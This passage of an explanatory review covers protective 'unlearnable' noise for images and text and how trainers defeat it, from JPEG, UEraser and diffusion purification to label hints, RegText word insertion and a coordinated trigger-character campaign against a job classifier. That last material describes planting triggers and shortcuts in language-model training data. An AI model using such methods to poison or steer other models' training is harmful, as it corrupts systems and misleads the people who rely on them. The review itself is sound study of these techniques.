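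JPEG is the safer choice for a trainer who doesn't know which noise they face, but it has a cost. Qin and colleagues used a quality setting of 10 out of 100, which removes real detail as well, and no model in their CIFAR-10 tests got above 85.44% with it. (They also list Gaussian blur as ineffective. However, they set its standard deviation to a tenth of a pixel, which leaves an image practically unchanged, so the result shows nothing about blurring.)

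### Strong augmentation

Most trainers already augment their images by randomly cropping and flipping them, so that the model sees more variety. Protective noise usually survives this and somewhat stronger augmentations, such as blending two images or erasing a random patch. One-pixel noise is the exception. Cutting and stitching images together raised accuracy from 14.69% to 64.72%, presumably because the marked pixel was often cut away.

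UEraser, which Qin and colleagues designed themselves, distorts colours and shapes much more. It makes several distorted versions of each image and, early in training, uses only the one with the highest loss. A high loss suggests that the distortion has broken the shortcut, so the model has to learn from the content. In a sense this reverses error-minimising noise, which is designed to lower the loss. UEraser brought accuracy to between 78% and 94% for all nine kinds of noise, so a trainer could use it without identifying the noise first.

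UEraser, the benchmark's strongest general method, comes from the benchmark's own designers, so an outside test is useful. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) ran it with their own training settings in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*. It reached 83.88% accuracy on images with error-minimising noise, ten points less than in Qin and colleagues' test, between 88% and 90% on five other kinds of noise, and 91.93% on clean images. The method still worked, with some loss of accuracy and a longer training run.

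Dang and colleagues mainly addressed a weakness of all these countermeasures, which is that if trainers rely on a short, public list of transformations, an owner can design noise that survives everything on the list. They therefore automated the search for effective mixtures from a set of up to 18 transformations. A surrogate model first trains on the protected images until it relies on the shortcut. The search then adjusts the mixture of transformations to raise the surrogate's loss, with penalties for changing the picture too much.

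On error-minimising noise, the search gave 80.0%, compared with 77.29% for random choices from the same set. Both were worse than UEraser's fixed list. The mixture also suited only the noise it was made for: applied to autoregressive noise it gave 22.10%, against 48.01% for random choices and 89.36% for UEraser. Dang and colleagues argue that their method would cope better with an owner who prepares for it, but they did not test this. As of October 2026, then, a trainer would gain nothing by switching. (Their scores for error-minimising and error-maximising noise are identical to the last digit for both kinds of search, so one set may be a copying error.)

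### Purification with generative models

A trainer can clean protected images with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing random noise step by step. The trainer adds enough random noise to mask the protective noise, and the diffusion model then restores a natural-looking picture. The model has learned what ordinary photographs look like, so it is unlikely to recreate the protective pattern.

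Qin and colleagues tested a method of this kind called AVATAR. It was the best countermeasure against error-maximising noise and nearly the best against autoregressive noise, but it did less well against error-minimising and one-pixel noise. Random noise probably masks fine-grained patterns more easily than smooth ones or a single extreme pixel. Adding more random noise would remove more of both the protection and the photograph.

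Purification was also the most effective countermeasure for models that learn from unlabelled images. Against two kinds of noise designed for such models, it raised accuracy from 47–67% to 82–84%.

### Larger photographs and stronger noise

Protective noise holds up better on larger photographs. On a hundred ImageNet classes, a ResNet-18 reached 72.44% accuracy when trained on clean images and 2.94% when trained on images with error-minimising noise. JPEG compression raised accuracy to 31.73% and UEraser raised it to 44.07%, about 60% of the clean model's gain over chance. For robust error-minimising noise, the best result was 42.14%.

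Qin and colleagues did not report adversarial training or purification for these photographs, however. This omission matters because in Fu and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, mild adversarial training closed nearly the whole gap for plain error-minimising noise. Robust noise held up better there too. The trainer's best result against it was 41.66%, at a limit of 4, where clean images gave 66.62%. Robust noise on large photographs is therefore the strongest case for the owner in these two studies, but the trainer still keeps more than half of the gain.

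An owner could also use stronger noise. When Qin and colleagues doubled the limit on pixel changes from 8 to 16 for error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of models trained on JPEG-compressed images fell from 80.72% to 55.96%. With UEraser, accuracy still reached 88.09%. Stronger noise is easier for people to see.

### Waiting for a better model

A trainer can also leave the images alone and change the model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues based their timing argument, described earlier, on this possibility.

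The experiments used FaceScrub, a set of more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, one person protected all of their published photographs with Fawkes or LowKey. The recognition system then searched its collection for the closest match to an unaltered photograph of that person.

The tools worked against an ordinary system, which misidentified protected people 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the tool, and unprotected people 8% of the time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then fine-tuned the system on original and altered photographs of half the celebrities, after which people who had protected their photographs were no harder to recognise than anyone else. This fine-tuning is easier than adversarial training because the model only has to resist noise that is already fixed.

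A more robust model is sometimes slightly less accurate on ordinary photographs, which might deter a company from using it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss by combining two models. Their system used MagFace, the more accurate model, and switched to the robust one only when MagFace's confidence was low. The combined system was at least as accurate on clean photographs as MagFace alone.

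They also tested whether a trainer could overcome the protection by waiting for newer models. Fawkes' original version substantially raised the error rate only on the model it had used as a surrogate. An April 2021 update raised the error rate to 100% on its new surrogate, but not on newer models such as MagFace. They then protected half of one person's photographs with the original version and half with the update. The error rate on the update's surrogate was now 6%, because the photographs protected with the original version were enough to identify the person. Even a single unprotected photograph greatly weakened the protection.

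The trainer's task may have been easier than in practice because the photographs were curated and only one person at a time used a tool. But the photographs were also aligned and of a fixed size, which favoured the tools because the noise did not have to survive unknown preprocessing. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also mention that a tool could be improved by giving each user secret random settings, so that a trainer couldn't practise on the public version. Nobody had built such a tool, and it wouldn't help against a trainer who waited for better models.

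The same problem occurs outside face recognition. The early layers of the pretrained classifiers described above filter out most protective noise, though their developers did not intend this. Trainers use these models because they are better, and the loss of protection is a side effect.

### Glaze and other tools for artists

Artists face a slightly different threat, in which someone fine-tunes an image generator on a few of their pictures and then produces new pictures in the same style. Glaze and Mist add noise that makes the generator process the pictures as if they had another style. Anti-DreamBooth adds noise that raises the generator's loss.

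Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested the three tools on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they cleaned 18 protected pictures in one of four ways, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. Crowd workers compared the results with pictures from a model fine-tuned on the unprotected originals. The workers should prefer the pictures made from protected art 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and near zero percent of the time if it worked perfectly.

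The most effective cleaning method used an ordinary upscaling model, which enlarges pictures and removes noise from them. With this method, the median artist's figure was above 40% for every tool, and results were about the same for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). The paper calls the best results indistinguishable from those with unprotected art, which is a little too strong for a figure of 40%. The description fits better when the trainer tries all four methods and keeps the best picture each time, as a determined trainer presumably would.

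Glaze often failed even without cleaning. Crowd workers preferred the pictures made from Glaze-protected art 30% of the time, while the Glaze team's results implied 10% at most. Hönig and colleagues traced this gap to small differences between the two teams' fine-tuning scripts, such as the software library and training settings, which artists cannot control.

The study covered only ten artists, and its crowd workers may miss differences that an artist would notice. Most of the artists the team approached did not want to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. The protection also varied a lot between artists, and lasted best for those whose style the generator imitated badly anyway.

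*Glaze* (2023) states that future attacks could defeat the tool and that anyone can still imitate a style from older, unprotected works. The Glaze team had objected to an earlier removal method because its designers relied on automatic scores and it worked poorly for lesser-known artists. Hönig and colleagues chose their human judges and contemporary artists partly to meet that objection.

After Hönig and colleagues shared their results, the Glaze team released version 2.1, which targets the methods in the study. The update did not help protect pictures that artists had already published with an older version. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the team also replied that upscaling and purification lower picture quality. *GLEAN* describes a removal model trained on pictures protected with version 2.1 and calls the results promising.

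### LightShed and general-purpose image editors

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to recognise protective noise. Because the protection tools are public, a trainer can collect many pictures with known protection. The model learns from these examples to reconstruct the noise without the picture's content. If it finds a clear pattern, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern.

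LightShed detected images protected with Nightshade, a concept-poisoning tool from the makers of Glaze, with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had earlier found that a simple detector identified face photographs altered by Fawkes or LowKey with 99.8% precision and recall.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains why protective noise can be removed. The noise is much more regular than the pictures it covers, so it takes up only a small part of the space of possible changes. Less regular noise might be harder to reconstruct, but it would still have to affect models the image's owner has never seen.

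If a trainer detects a protected picture and throws it away, an artist who only wanted to stay out of the training set has succeeded. Removing the noise is a bigger problem for the owner, especially for Nightshade as a deterrent, because a trainer only has to train a remover once and can then use it on any number of pictures.

By early 2026 a trainer no longer needed a specialised remover. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can strip protective noise when a user asks in plain words. In eight case studies covering six protections, these models did better than the specialised attacks. Trainers could also gain this ability simply by waiting, because people developed the models to edit pictures and the ability to remove noise came with that.

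### Guarantees against future trainers

In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2025), Derui Wang and colleagues offer data owners a limited guarantee of protection. They train a surrogate model on the protected data, shift its parameters at random many times, and record the clean test accuracy each time. From these figures they compute a ceiling on accuracy that holds, with a stated probability, for randomly shifted versions of any model whose parameters lie within a fixed distance of the surrogate's.

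This rules out recovering accuracy by slightly adjusting a model trained on protected data. It does not cover a trainer who converts the images to greyscale before training, uses another architecture or starts from a pretrained model, since any of these can produce parameters far from the surrogate's.

Protective noise probably cannot limit how well models learn under every training method if people can still use the images. If a person can see that a protected photograph shows a cat, the photograph still contains the information needed to learn what cats look like, and a model that relies on the same features people do could learn from it.

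## Word substitution and the difficulty of discrete text

Protective noise for images works because thousands of tiny changes to pixel values add up to a large effect on the model. Pixel values come in steps, but a step from 120 to 121 is too small to notice. In text, the smallest possible change is to a whole character or word, and readers can see it. To alter the word "good", for example, an owner has to change at least one letter or replace the whole word.

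A language model represents each token as an embedding, which is a list of continuous numbers. A data owner could shift those numbers slightly, as with pixels, but has to publish words. A shifted embedding doesn't correspond to any word, as Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) point out in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. Replacing it with the nearest word can reverse the meaning. In their baseline classifier for film reviews, the third-nearest word to "good" was "bad", because the two words fit into the same places in a sentence.

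### Ranking words with a gradient

The gradient can still help an owner choose between words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 19-word review allows about 190,000 one-word substitutions, and running the model on every one would take far too long. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a cheaper way while looking for edits that fool trained classifiers. They run the model once forward and once backward, and estimate the effect of every possible substitution from the resulting gradient. If $e_w$ is the embedding of the current word and $e_s$ that of its replacement, the loss changes by roughly

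$$\Delta L \approx (e_s - e_w) \cdot \nabla_{e_w} L$$

Take embeddings with only two numbers. The current word is at (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (−1, 0.5). The owner wants to lower the loss and has two candidates:

- A synonym at (0.3, 0.1) differs from the word by (0.1, 0). The predicted change is 0.1 × (−1) + 0 × 0.5 = −0.1.
- A symbol such as "@" at (1.5, −0.5) differs by (1.3, −0.6). The predicted change is 1.3 × (−1) + (−0.6) × 0.5 = −1.6.

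The symbol has 16 times the predicted effect, but it doesn't mean the same thing as the word. A rule requiring replacements to have similar meanings would forbid the effective edit and allow the weak one.

The prediction treats the loss as a straight line, so it is reliable only for small steps. Suppose the model is a two-label classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The loss can't go below zero, so it can't fall by the 1.6 predicted for the symbol. If the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the embedding's two numbers, the symbol actually lowers the loss by 0.65 and the synonym by 0.095. The prediction ranks the two substitutions correctly but greatly overstates the effect of the symbol, whose embedding is farther from the original word's.

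The symbol still reduces learning more than the synonym does when we use the true figures. The factor $1-p$, which sets how strongly a text changes the model, drops from 0.5 to 0.45 with the synonym and to 0.04 with the symbol. The text would therefore change the model 90% as strongly as the original with the synonym, and 8% as strongly with the symbol.

Researchers who use this estimate on real models have had to work around its errors. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) computes the true loss for each of the 50 best-ranked words. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, used the estimate to search for tokens that confuse large language models. They searched only the 32 nearest tokens at each step because their results got worse when they looked further away. This is a problem for a data owner because the estimate works best for nearby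 words, which also change the loss least.

### The search in *Make Text Unlearnable*

Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Make Text Unlearnable*, used the word ranking to adapt Huang and colleagues' error-minimising noise to text. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who wrote *When Priors Backfire*.) An edit consists of a position $p$ and a new word $s$. If $x_i^{p \to s}$ is text $x_i$ after the edit, the objective is

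$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{(p,\,s)} L\big(f_\theta(x_i^{p \to s}),\, y_i\big)$$

This is the min-min objective from images, with a word edit in place of the noise. Since nobody can take a small step from one word to another, a search replaces projected gradient descent:

1. Run the surrogate forward and backward once on a text, which gives a gradient for the word at every position.
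2. Multiply these gradients by the embeddings of the whole vocabulary, which gives a score for every word at every position.
3. Start from the lowest score and make the first substitution that satisfies the limits.
4. Train the surrogate on the edited texts for 30 batches (10 for question answering), then compute a new round of edits. Stop when the surrogate's test score no longer improves.

(The published score leaves out $e_w$. This makes no difference between candidates for one position, but it can change which position wins.)

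Li and colleagues allow one edit per text, and for question answering they never change the answer. A replacement must also have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word. They follow *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which measures similarity with a separate set of word vectors, adjusted so that a word's nearest neighbours are its synonyms. The same limit applied to the model's own embeddings would allow the symbol in the two-number example, because its cosine similarity with the word is 0.71.

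### Edits that keep the meaning lose their effect

A limit of 0.5 is loose. In one film review, the search changed "humor and lightness" to "humor and commander-in-chief". In another case, it replaced "charming" with "award-winning". With a limit of 0.9 it chose "lovely" instead, a much better substitute, but the search became much slower and the edits hardly protected the data.

Readers also require a similarity of about 0.9 between a word and its substitute to agree that a text has kept its meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether edits from two well-known synonym-substitution attacks preserved meaning. These attacks aim to fool a trained classifier rather than to make text unlearnable, but they search for words in a similar way. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree", the edits scored 3.28 and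 2.70. After further surveys, the team set the minimum similarity at 0.9 between the two words and 0.98 between the original and edited texts.

With these limits and a grammar checker, one attack's success rate on short film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Removing only the word limit raised it to 52.9%, while removing only the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%. So most of the attack's success came from substituting words that were not close enough in meaning.

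Even a strict limit does not guarantee a good substitute. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined the 30 nearest neighbours of each replaced word in the synonym-adjusted vectors. On average, only about one of the 30 was a listed synonym, and it was usually a synonym for a different sense of the word. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend", but not in "I highly recommend it". Cosine similarity was only slightly better than chance at separating synonyms for the right sense from those for the wrong sense.

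An owner therefore has few safe substitutions to choose from, and few of those have much effect. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a similarity above 0.8 to the original word and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. Under these limits, they could make a sentiment classifier mislabel only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

### The first round of edits worked best

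Li and colleagues tested their search on three datasets:

- SST-2 consists of film reviews with a positive or negative label, about 19 words long on average.
- AG-News consists of news articles in four categories (world, sports, business and science), about 43 words long.
- SQuAD consists of passages with questions whose answers appear in the passage. The passages are over 100 words long.

They trained small models from scratch. For the first two datasets, they used an LSTM with 3.8 million parameters, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. For SQuAD, they used a question-answering network with 2.5 million parameters.

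Li and colleagues applied the similarity limit only to SST-2 because it slowed the search too much on longer texts. They argue that changing one word is unlikely to alter the meaning of a long text. That is often true, but one word can reverse the main claim of a news report. Even without the limit, a single round of edits took about 4 hours for 3,200 AG-News articles and more than 10 hours for 1,000 SQuAD questions. As the team acknowledges, 1,000 questions are too few to train a good question-answering model, so the SQuAD test only compares two weak models.

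The edits made the text unlearnable on all three datasets. Surprisingly, on SST-2 and AG-News the first round of edits protected the data better than the last, even though Li and colleagues computed the first round on a surrogate with random parameters and only then began alternating between training and editing.

The substituted words show why. In the first round, no substitute appeared in more than one class. Five words made up 91% to 100% of the edits in each AG-News category, 87% in SST-2's positive film reviews and 60% in its negative ones. Later rounds also relied on a few words, but some of these appeared in several classes. In the second round on SST-2, 36% of the substitutes appeared in both positive and negative reviews, so they were a less reliable sign of the label. In SQuAD, the edits were always within one word of the answer, and five words made up 98% of them.

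The untrained surrogate probably makes such consistent edits because it can't yet distinguish one text from another, so its gradient points in much the same direction for every text with the same label. The same few words therefore get the lowest scores.

These first edits barely reduced the error. In Li and colleagues' example of an untrained LSTM, the edit lowered the loss only from 0.6931 to 0.6833. The estimate had the right direction but predicted a drop of 0.0004, about 25 times too small. The edits were effective because they marked the label consistently, which gave the model a shortcut it could learn quickly in training. Error-minimising noise works in much the same way in images.

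### Label hints

If the mark only needs to be consistent, the owner can choose it by hand. Li and colleagues dropped the search and added a symbol for each class, which they call a label hint. A positive review might end in "!" and a negative one in "@". For question answering, they put a symbol around the answer. This takes no computation or surrogate model, and it leaves the original words unchanged.

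They tested the hints on BERT, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters, and on RoBERTa, a similar model with 125 million. On SST-2, the hints kept BERT from learning to classify unmarked reviews, whether the symbol was at the beginning, middle or end of the training reviews. RoBERTa also failed to learn question answering from the marked SQuAD passages.

Pretraining didn't prevent this, although it defeats most protective noise on images. One difference is that a "!" is an ordinary input for the model, unlike faint noise in a photograph. Still, BERT is tiny by 2026 standards, and Java and colleagues later tested inserted words on larger models, with more mixed results.

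Li and colleagues also measured the size of the gradient while BERT trained on the marked reviews. It fell to nearly zero after about 250 steps, the same stalling that gradient starvation causes when models train on images.

They conclude that no information leaks from the text once a model has reached this state. This may hold for later training, but it doesn't cover the first 250 steps, when the gradient was still large and the model used the words along with the symbols. Image models have learned usable features in this kind of early phase. Testing whether the same happens with text would require retraining BERT's last layer on a few unmarked reviews and measuring its performance.

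### Marking one class or part of the data

Owners can also protect a single class. Li and colleagues marked all AG-News articles in the "World" category by adding the letter "a" and left the other three categories unmarked. BERT then classified only 1.5% of unmarked world news correctly, compared with 93% of the other articles. Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment earlier with images, protecting only the birds.

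An accuracy of 1.5% is far below the 25% expected from guessing. The model had apparently learned that an article without the symbol is never world news, which was true of the training data. The result therefore depends on every world article having the symbol. If a trainer added world articles without it from another source, the model would learn that world news can also come without the symbol. A trainer who checked accuracy by category would also notice the problem at once.

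In practice, some authors will mark their texts and others won't. To simulate this, Li and colleagues marked only a share of the training texts. They then compared the scores of a model trained on the unmarked texts alone and one trained with the marked texts added. As a control, they added the same extra texts without the symbols. The table shows how many points the extra texts added to the score.

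| Dataset | Share marked | Gain from adding the marked texts | Gain from adding the same texts unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 95% | +1 | +6 |
| SST-2 | 90% | +1 | +4 |
| SST-2 | 80% | 0 | +2 |
| SQuAD | 80% | −9 | +12 |

On SST-2, the marked reviews contributed little or nothing. Because the published gains are whole numbers, the marked reviews at 90% could have kept anywhere from about a tenth to two-fifths of their normal value. The SQuAD result is much clearer because adding the marked passages made the model worse.

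The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the marks work even if only a small proportion of users add them. The experiments don't test this, since 80% to 95% of the texts carried a mark. The claim may still be true, because a model can learn a reliable symbol from a few examples. But if only 5% of users take part, the other users' texts are enough to train a good model, so the marks would at most keep the participants' own texts from improving it.

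### What label hints depend on

Label hints work only if the task has fixed labels and the data owner knows them. A film critic knows whether a review is positive, but not whether a trainer wants to predict sentiment. Li and colleagues worry about models that infer an author's age, gender or political views from their posts. A "!" that marks positive reviews would not stop a model from learning these traits, and an author would need a separate mark for each task.

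Question answering is harder still, because the owner has to guess the questions. SQuAD contains more than 100,000 questions about some 500 articles, or about 200 per article. An owner who marked the answers to all of them would fill the page with symbols, but the trainer could still ask about any answers left unmarked.

All the authors also have to use the same mark for the same label. If some end their positive reviews in "@", the symbol no longer predicts the label perfectly, and the model can reduce its remaining errors by learning from the words. Ordinary writers who end angry reviews with an exclamation mark also make the marks less predictive.

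*Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such mistakes matter for a related kind of coordination. In its experiments, a group of people tries to steer a job classifier by putting the character "{" after every 20 words of their résumés and changing the job label to one they have agreed on. The group wants the classifier to learn to give that label to any résumé with the character, whereas unlearnable data is meant to keep a model from learning.

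When 0.5% of people took part and followed the instructions exactly, the method worked nearly every time. When a large share of them used wrong characters and wrong labels, the success rate fell below 60%. A group half that size did better when 10% of its members made mistakes than the larger group did when 40% made mistakes. Errors in the character alone did less damage. Strangers who post reviews on different websites would probably make many errors of both kinds.

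Finally, the method works only if nobody removes the symbols, which Li and colleagues see as the main threat to it. They argue that existing techniques for removing bias wouldn't easily find the symbols, because those techniques target known concepts such as gender or require a guess about what the bias is.

A trainer does not need anything so sophisticated, however. If "@" ends every negative review and no positive one, counting the symbols in each class will expose it, and one line of code will remove it. Many trainers would delete it without looking for it. Miyato and colleagues, for instance, replaced all punctuation with spaces before training in their 2016 experiments, which would have erased both "!" and "@". A letter such as "a" would survive that step, but the count would still expose it.

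### Text without labels

People who fine-tune language models today mostly want them to follow instructions, solve problems and write. Zhao and colleagues note that these tasks have open-ended answers and no class labels for a protection to exploit. A model can learn to use a "!" to predict that a review is positive, but no single symbol is enough to predict the next paragraph of an essay.

An inserted symbol that makes one token easier to predict barely changes the loss on a whole passage. Suppose a model trains on a passage of 200 tokens with an average loss of 3. If the symbol makes one of them perfectly predictable, the average falls only to 2.985, and the model learns from the other 199 as before. A symbol at the end of the passage makes none of them easier to predict, because the model predicts each token only from the ones before it.

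To make the whole passage easy to predict, the owner would have to reveal each word before the model has to predict it. Printing each word twice would make only the second copy trivial to predict. The model would still have to predict the first copy, and so would still learn from the text.

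## Inserted words against large pretrained models

Label hints such as "@" are easy to find and delete. Java and colleagues propose RegText, which inserts real words from the dataset instead. They tested it on models much larger than BERT, with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, and on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

RegText builds on a kind of shortcut that arises by accident. Reviews of Christopher Nolan's films tend to be positive, so a model may learn to treat "Nolan" as praise, although a reader can't tell from the name whether the reviewer liked the film. RegText looks for words like this and adds them to every text with the matching label.

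### How RegText ranks and inserts words

RegText first removes punctuation and common function words, then scores every remaining word $w$ for each label $y$. With the settings in the paper, the score is

$$\text{score}(w, y) = \log_2 \frac{p(w,y)^3}{p(w)\,p(y)} - 2\log_2(1 + F_w)$$

Here $p(w,y)$ is the probability of finding the word in a text with that label, $p(w)$ and $p(y)$ are the overall probabilities of the word and the label, and $F_w$ is the number of times the word occurs. The first term is a variant of pointwise mutual information, which measures how strongly a word and a label are associated. The second term penalises frequent words, to exclude words such as "good" that express the label.

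The table ranks five words for the label "positive". The counts are invented, and the scores leave out a constant that is the same for every word.

| Word | Occurrences | In positive reviews | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| edie | 60 | 60 | 11.81 | −0.05 |
| nolan | 100 | 80 | 12.32 | −0.99 |
| good | 10,000 | 6,500 | 24.71 | −1.86 |
| (a word used once) | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
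| movie | 40,000 | 20,000 | 27.58 | −3.00 |

Without the penalty, "movie" would win simply because it is so common. With the penalty, "edie" wins because it never appears in a negative review. If $n$ is the number of occurrences in texts with label $y$, the score simplifies to

$$3\log_2\frac{n}{F_w} + 2\log_2\frac{F_w}{1+F_w}$$

plus the constant. The second term is close to zero for any word that occurs more than a few dozen times, so the ranking depends almost entirely on $n/F_w$, the share of a word's occurrences that fall in one class. Between two words that never leave their class, the formula actually prefers the more frequent one. RegText still tends to pick uncommon words, but only because common words turn up in every class.

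RegText then inserts the top-ranked words at random positions in each text of more than ten words, up to ten times per text. For AG-News and IMDb, a collection of film reviews, Java and colleagues used one word per class. For the Polarity tasks, they used ten. In their examples, "boll" (probably from the director Uwe Boll) marks negative film reviews, "karzai" marks world news and "piston" marks sport. (The paper gives the insertion rate as 1% of a text's words, but its news examples contain about two insertions in 25 words.)

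Ranking and inserting took 27 seconds for 18,126 examples, whereas the word search described earlier needed hours for a few thousand texts. The insertions seem noticeable in some texts, such as an article on Formula One that mentions "a stinging attack piston on Silverstone", although Java and colleagues call them imperceptible.

### The frequency argument

Java and colleagues justify their preference for rare words with information theory. An event with probability $P$ carries $-\log_2 P$ bits of information, so a rare word carries more than a common one. They add up the gradients for a word's embedding over all its occurrences in training, and suggest that the size $\phi$ of this sum is proportional to the word's information:

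$$\phi(w) \approx c \cdot \left(-\log_2 \frac{F_w}{N}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of words in the dataset and $c$ is a constant. As a word becomes very frequent, they argue, its information falls to zero, and its influence on training falls with it.

That last step is wrong. A word's information reaches zero only if its probability reaches 1, which would mean that the dataset contained no other word. In the 2024 version of the paper, Java and colleagues assume that the probability does not approach 1, which rules out their conclusion. In the 2025 version, they drop the assumption and call the proportionality a hypothesis, but keep the limit of zero.

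The word "the" makes up roughly 5% of English text, so it carries about 4.3 bits regardless of dataset size. A word that occurs once in a million words carries 19.9 bits. If the hypothesis were right, the rare word's summed gradient would be less than five times that of "the", and the influence of "the" would not vanish.

The evidence for the frequency argument is therefore empirical. Java and colleagues trained a small LSTM from scratch to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, and found that the summed gradient fell as words became more frequent. They did not repeat the measurement on a pretrained model.

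Another, simpler explanation for the pattern is that common words occur in both positive and negative texts, which push a word's embedding in opposite directions, so the gradients partly cancel when summed. If so, rarity matters less than whether a word occurs in only one class, which is mostly what the ranking measures.

Inserting "edie" throughout the positive reviews also turns a rare word into one of the more common words in the training set, so by the frequency argument it should lose much of its influence. Shortcut learning explains RegText better, because the word predicts the label perfectly however often it occurs.

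### Results on classification tasks

The table shows the retained gain for each model, followed by the gain over the zero-shot score with RegText and with clean data.

| Model | IMDb | AG-News | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-Instruct | −264% (−5.80 of 2.20) | −87% (−10.73 of 12.27) | 76% (26.72 of 35.39) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% (9.08 of 23.79) | 6% (3.53 of 56.53) | 40% (12.51 of 31.30) |
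| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −6% (−0.60 of 9.40) | 12% (4.97 of 40.97) | −104% (−7.53 of 7.27) |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B | −37% (−3.53 of 9.47) | −39% (−10.97 of 28.03) | 84% (42.50 of 50.62) |
| Mistral-v0.3-7B-Instruct | −900% (−20.70 of 2.30) | −124% (−9.97 of 8.03) | 47% (7.14 of 15.17) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −66% (−4.10 of 6.22) | 28% (5.61 of 20.13) | 51% (4.22 of 8.35) |

("Instruct" marks versions that their developers had already trained to follow instructions.)

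On AG-News, RegText comes close to what most data owners want. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.53 points from training on the protected articles instead of 56.53, and no model kept more than 28% of its gain. Every model reached 100% accuracy on the protected training articles, so the run would look very successful to the trainer.

On Polarity, by contrast, five of the six models kept between 40% and 84% of their gain. Mistral-v0.3-7B improved by 42.50 points, so an owner who published these texts would have greatly helped the trainer. Across all three datasets, RegText pushed the model below its zero-shot score in nine of 18 cases. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4o and Llama drop below their zero-shot performance, but GPT-4o-mini did so only on IMDb, and the basic Llama model improved on all three datasets.

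The size of these effects is uncertain. For Llama-3.1-8B on Polarity, the main results imply a final score of 45.87, but an appendix gives 40.92. Using the appendix score would lower the retained gain from 40% to 24%.

Java and colleagues also report that RegText beats the word substitution that Li, Liu and Gao proposed in *Make Text Unlearnable*, but the comparison is unfair. Because the search for substitutions is so slow, Java and colleagues altered only 3,200 of 96,000 AG-News articles and 500 of 22,500 IMDb reviews, and left the rest clean. Li, Liu and Gao never suggested that changing 3% of a dataset would protect it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 11 points higher on AG-News with the few altered articles than with entirely clean data, so differences of ten points can apparently arise for reasons unrelated to protection.

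### Random words, augmentation and counting

Inserted words might harm training even if they have no connection with the label. Java and colleagues tested this on Polarity by inserting random words from the dataset at the same positions as RegText's words. Llama-3.1-8B gained 31.30 points with clean data, 20.25 with random words and 12.51 with RegText, so random words account for more than half of the reduction. The Instruct version gained 7.27 points with clean data and 2.86 with random words, but lost 7.53 with RegText. RegText's ranking clearly adds to the harm, but random words alone produce a good part of it.

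Java and colleagues also tried augmentation as a countermeasure, randomly replacing words with synonyms, misspelling some and adding others. With augmentation, Llama-3.1-8B gained 18.52 points from the protected Polarity texts and 29.44 from the clean ones, a retained gain of 63%, up from 40% without augmentation. They stress that this is still well short of clean performance, but the retained gain rose even though random edits only occasionally hit an inserted word.

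The RegText experiments did not test paraphrasing, the obvious next step for a trainer with access to a language model. They also did not test deleting the added words, which a trainer can find by counting, as with label hints, or by running RegText's own formula on the protected data. Because RegText only adds words, deleting them restores the original text almost exactly.

### The 2026 retest

In July 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared their method, TextCloak, with baselines that included RegText and the word substitution from *Make Text Unlearnable*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on six datasets covering science questions, mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension, programming and medicine. Each protected training set had about 1,200 examples, except the programming set, HumanEval, which had 100. As a control, they added five random tokens to the beginning or end of each text.

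The zero-shot average was 58.3. The last column leaves out HumanEval, whose test set had only 32 problems, each worth three points.

| Change to the training text | Average score | Drop from clean | Retained gain | Drop without HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 69.4 | | 100% | |
| RegText | 67.6 | 1.8 | 84% | 2.0 |
| Word substitution | 67.5 | 1.9 | 83% | 1.7 |
| Random tokens at the beginning | 67.7 | 1.7 | 85% | 1.0 |
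| Random tokens at the end | 66.7 | 2.7 | 76% | 2.0 |

Averaged over all benchmarks, five random tokens at the end of a text protect it better than either method, but only because of HumanEval. Without HumanEval, RegText and these random tokens both lower the average by 2.0 points, so the fairer reading is that carefully chosen words did no better than random ones. RegText's largest drops were 3.2 points, on mathematics and reading comprehension, where the model still kept 82% and 75% of its gain, respectively.

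Zhao and colleagues also tried RegText on other models, including Phi-4, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and larger and smaller versions of Qwen3. With HumanEval again excluded, models trained on RegText data did at least as well as those trained on clean data in 11 of 20 cases, and fell below their zero-shot scores in two. In one of those two, Llama on the science questions, adding random tokens at the end lowered the score far more than RegText did.

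### Why inserted words lose their effect

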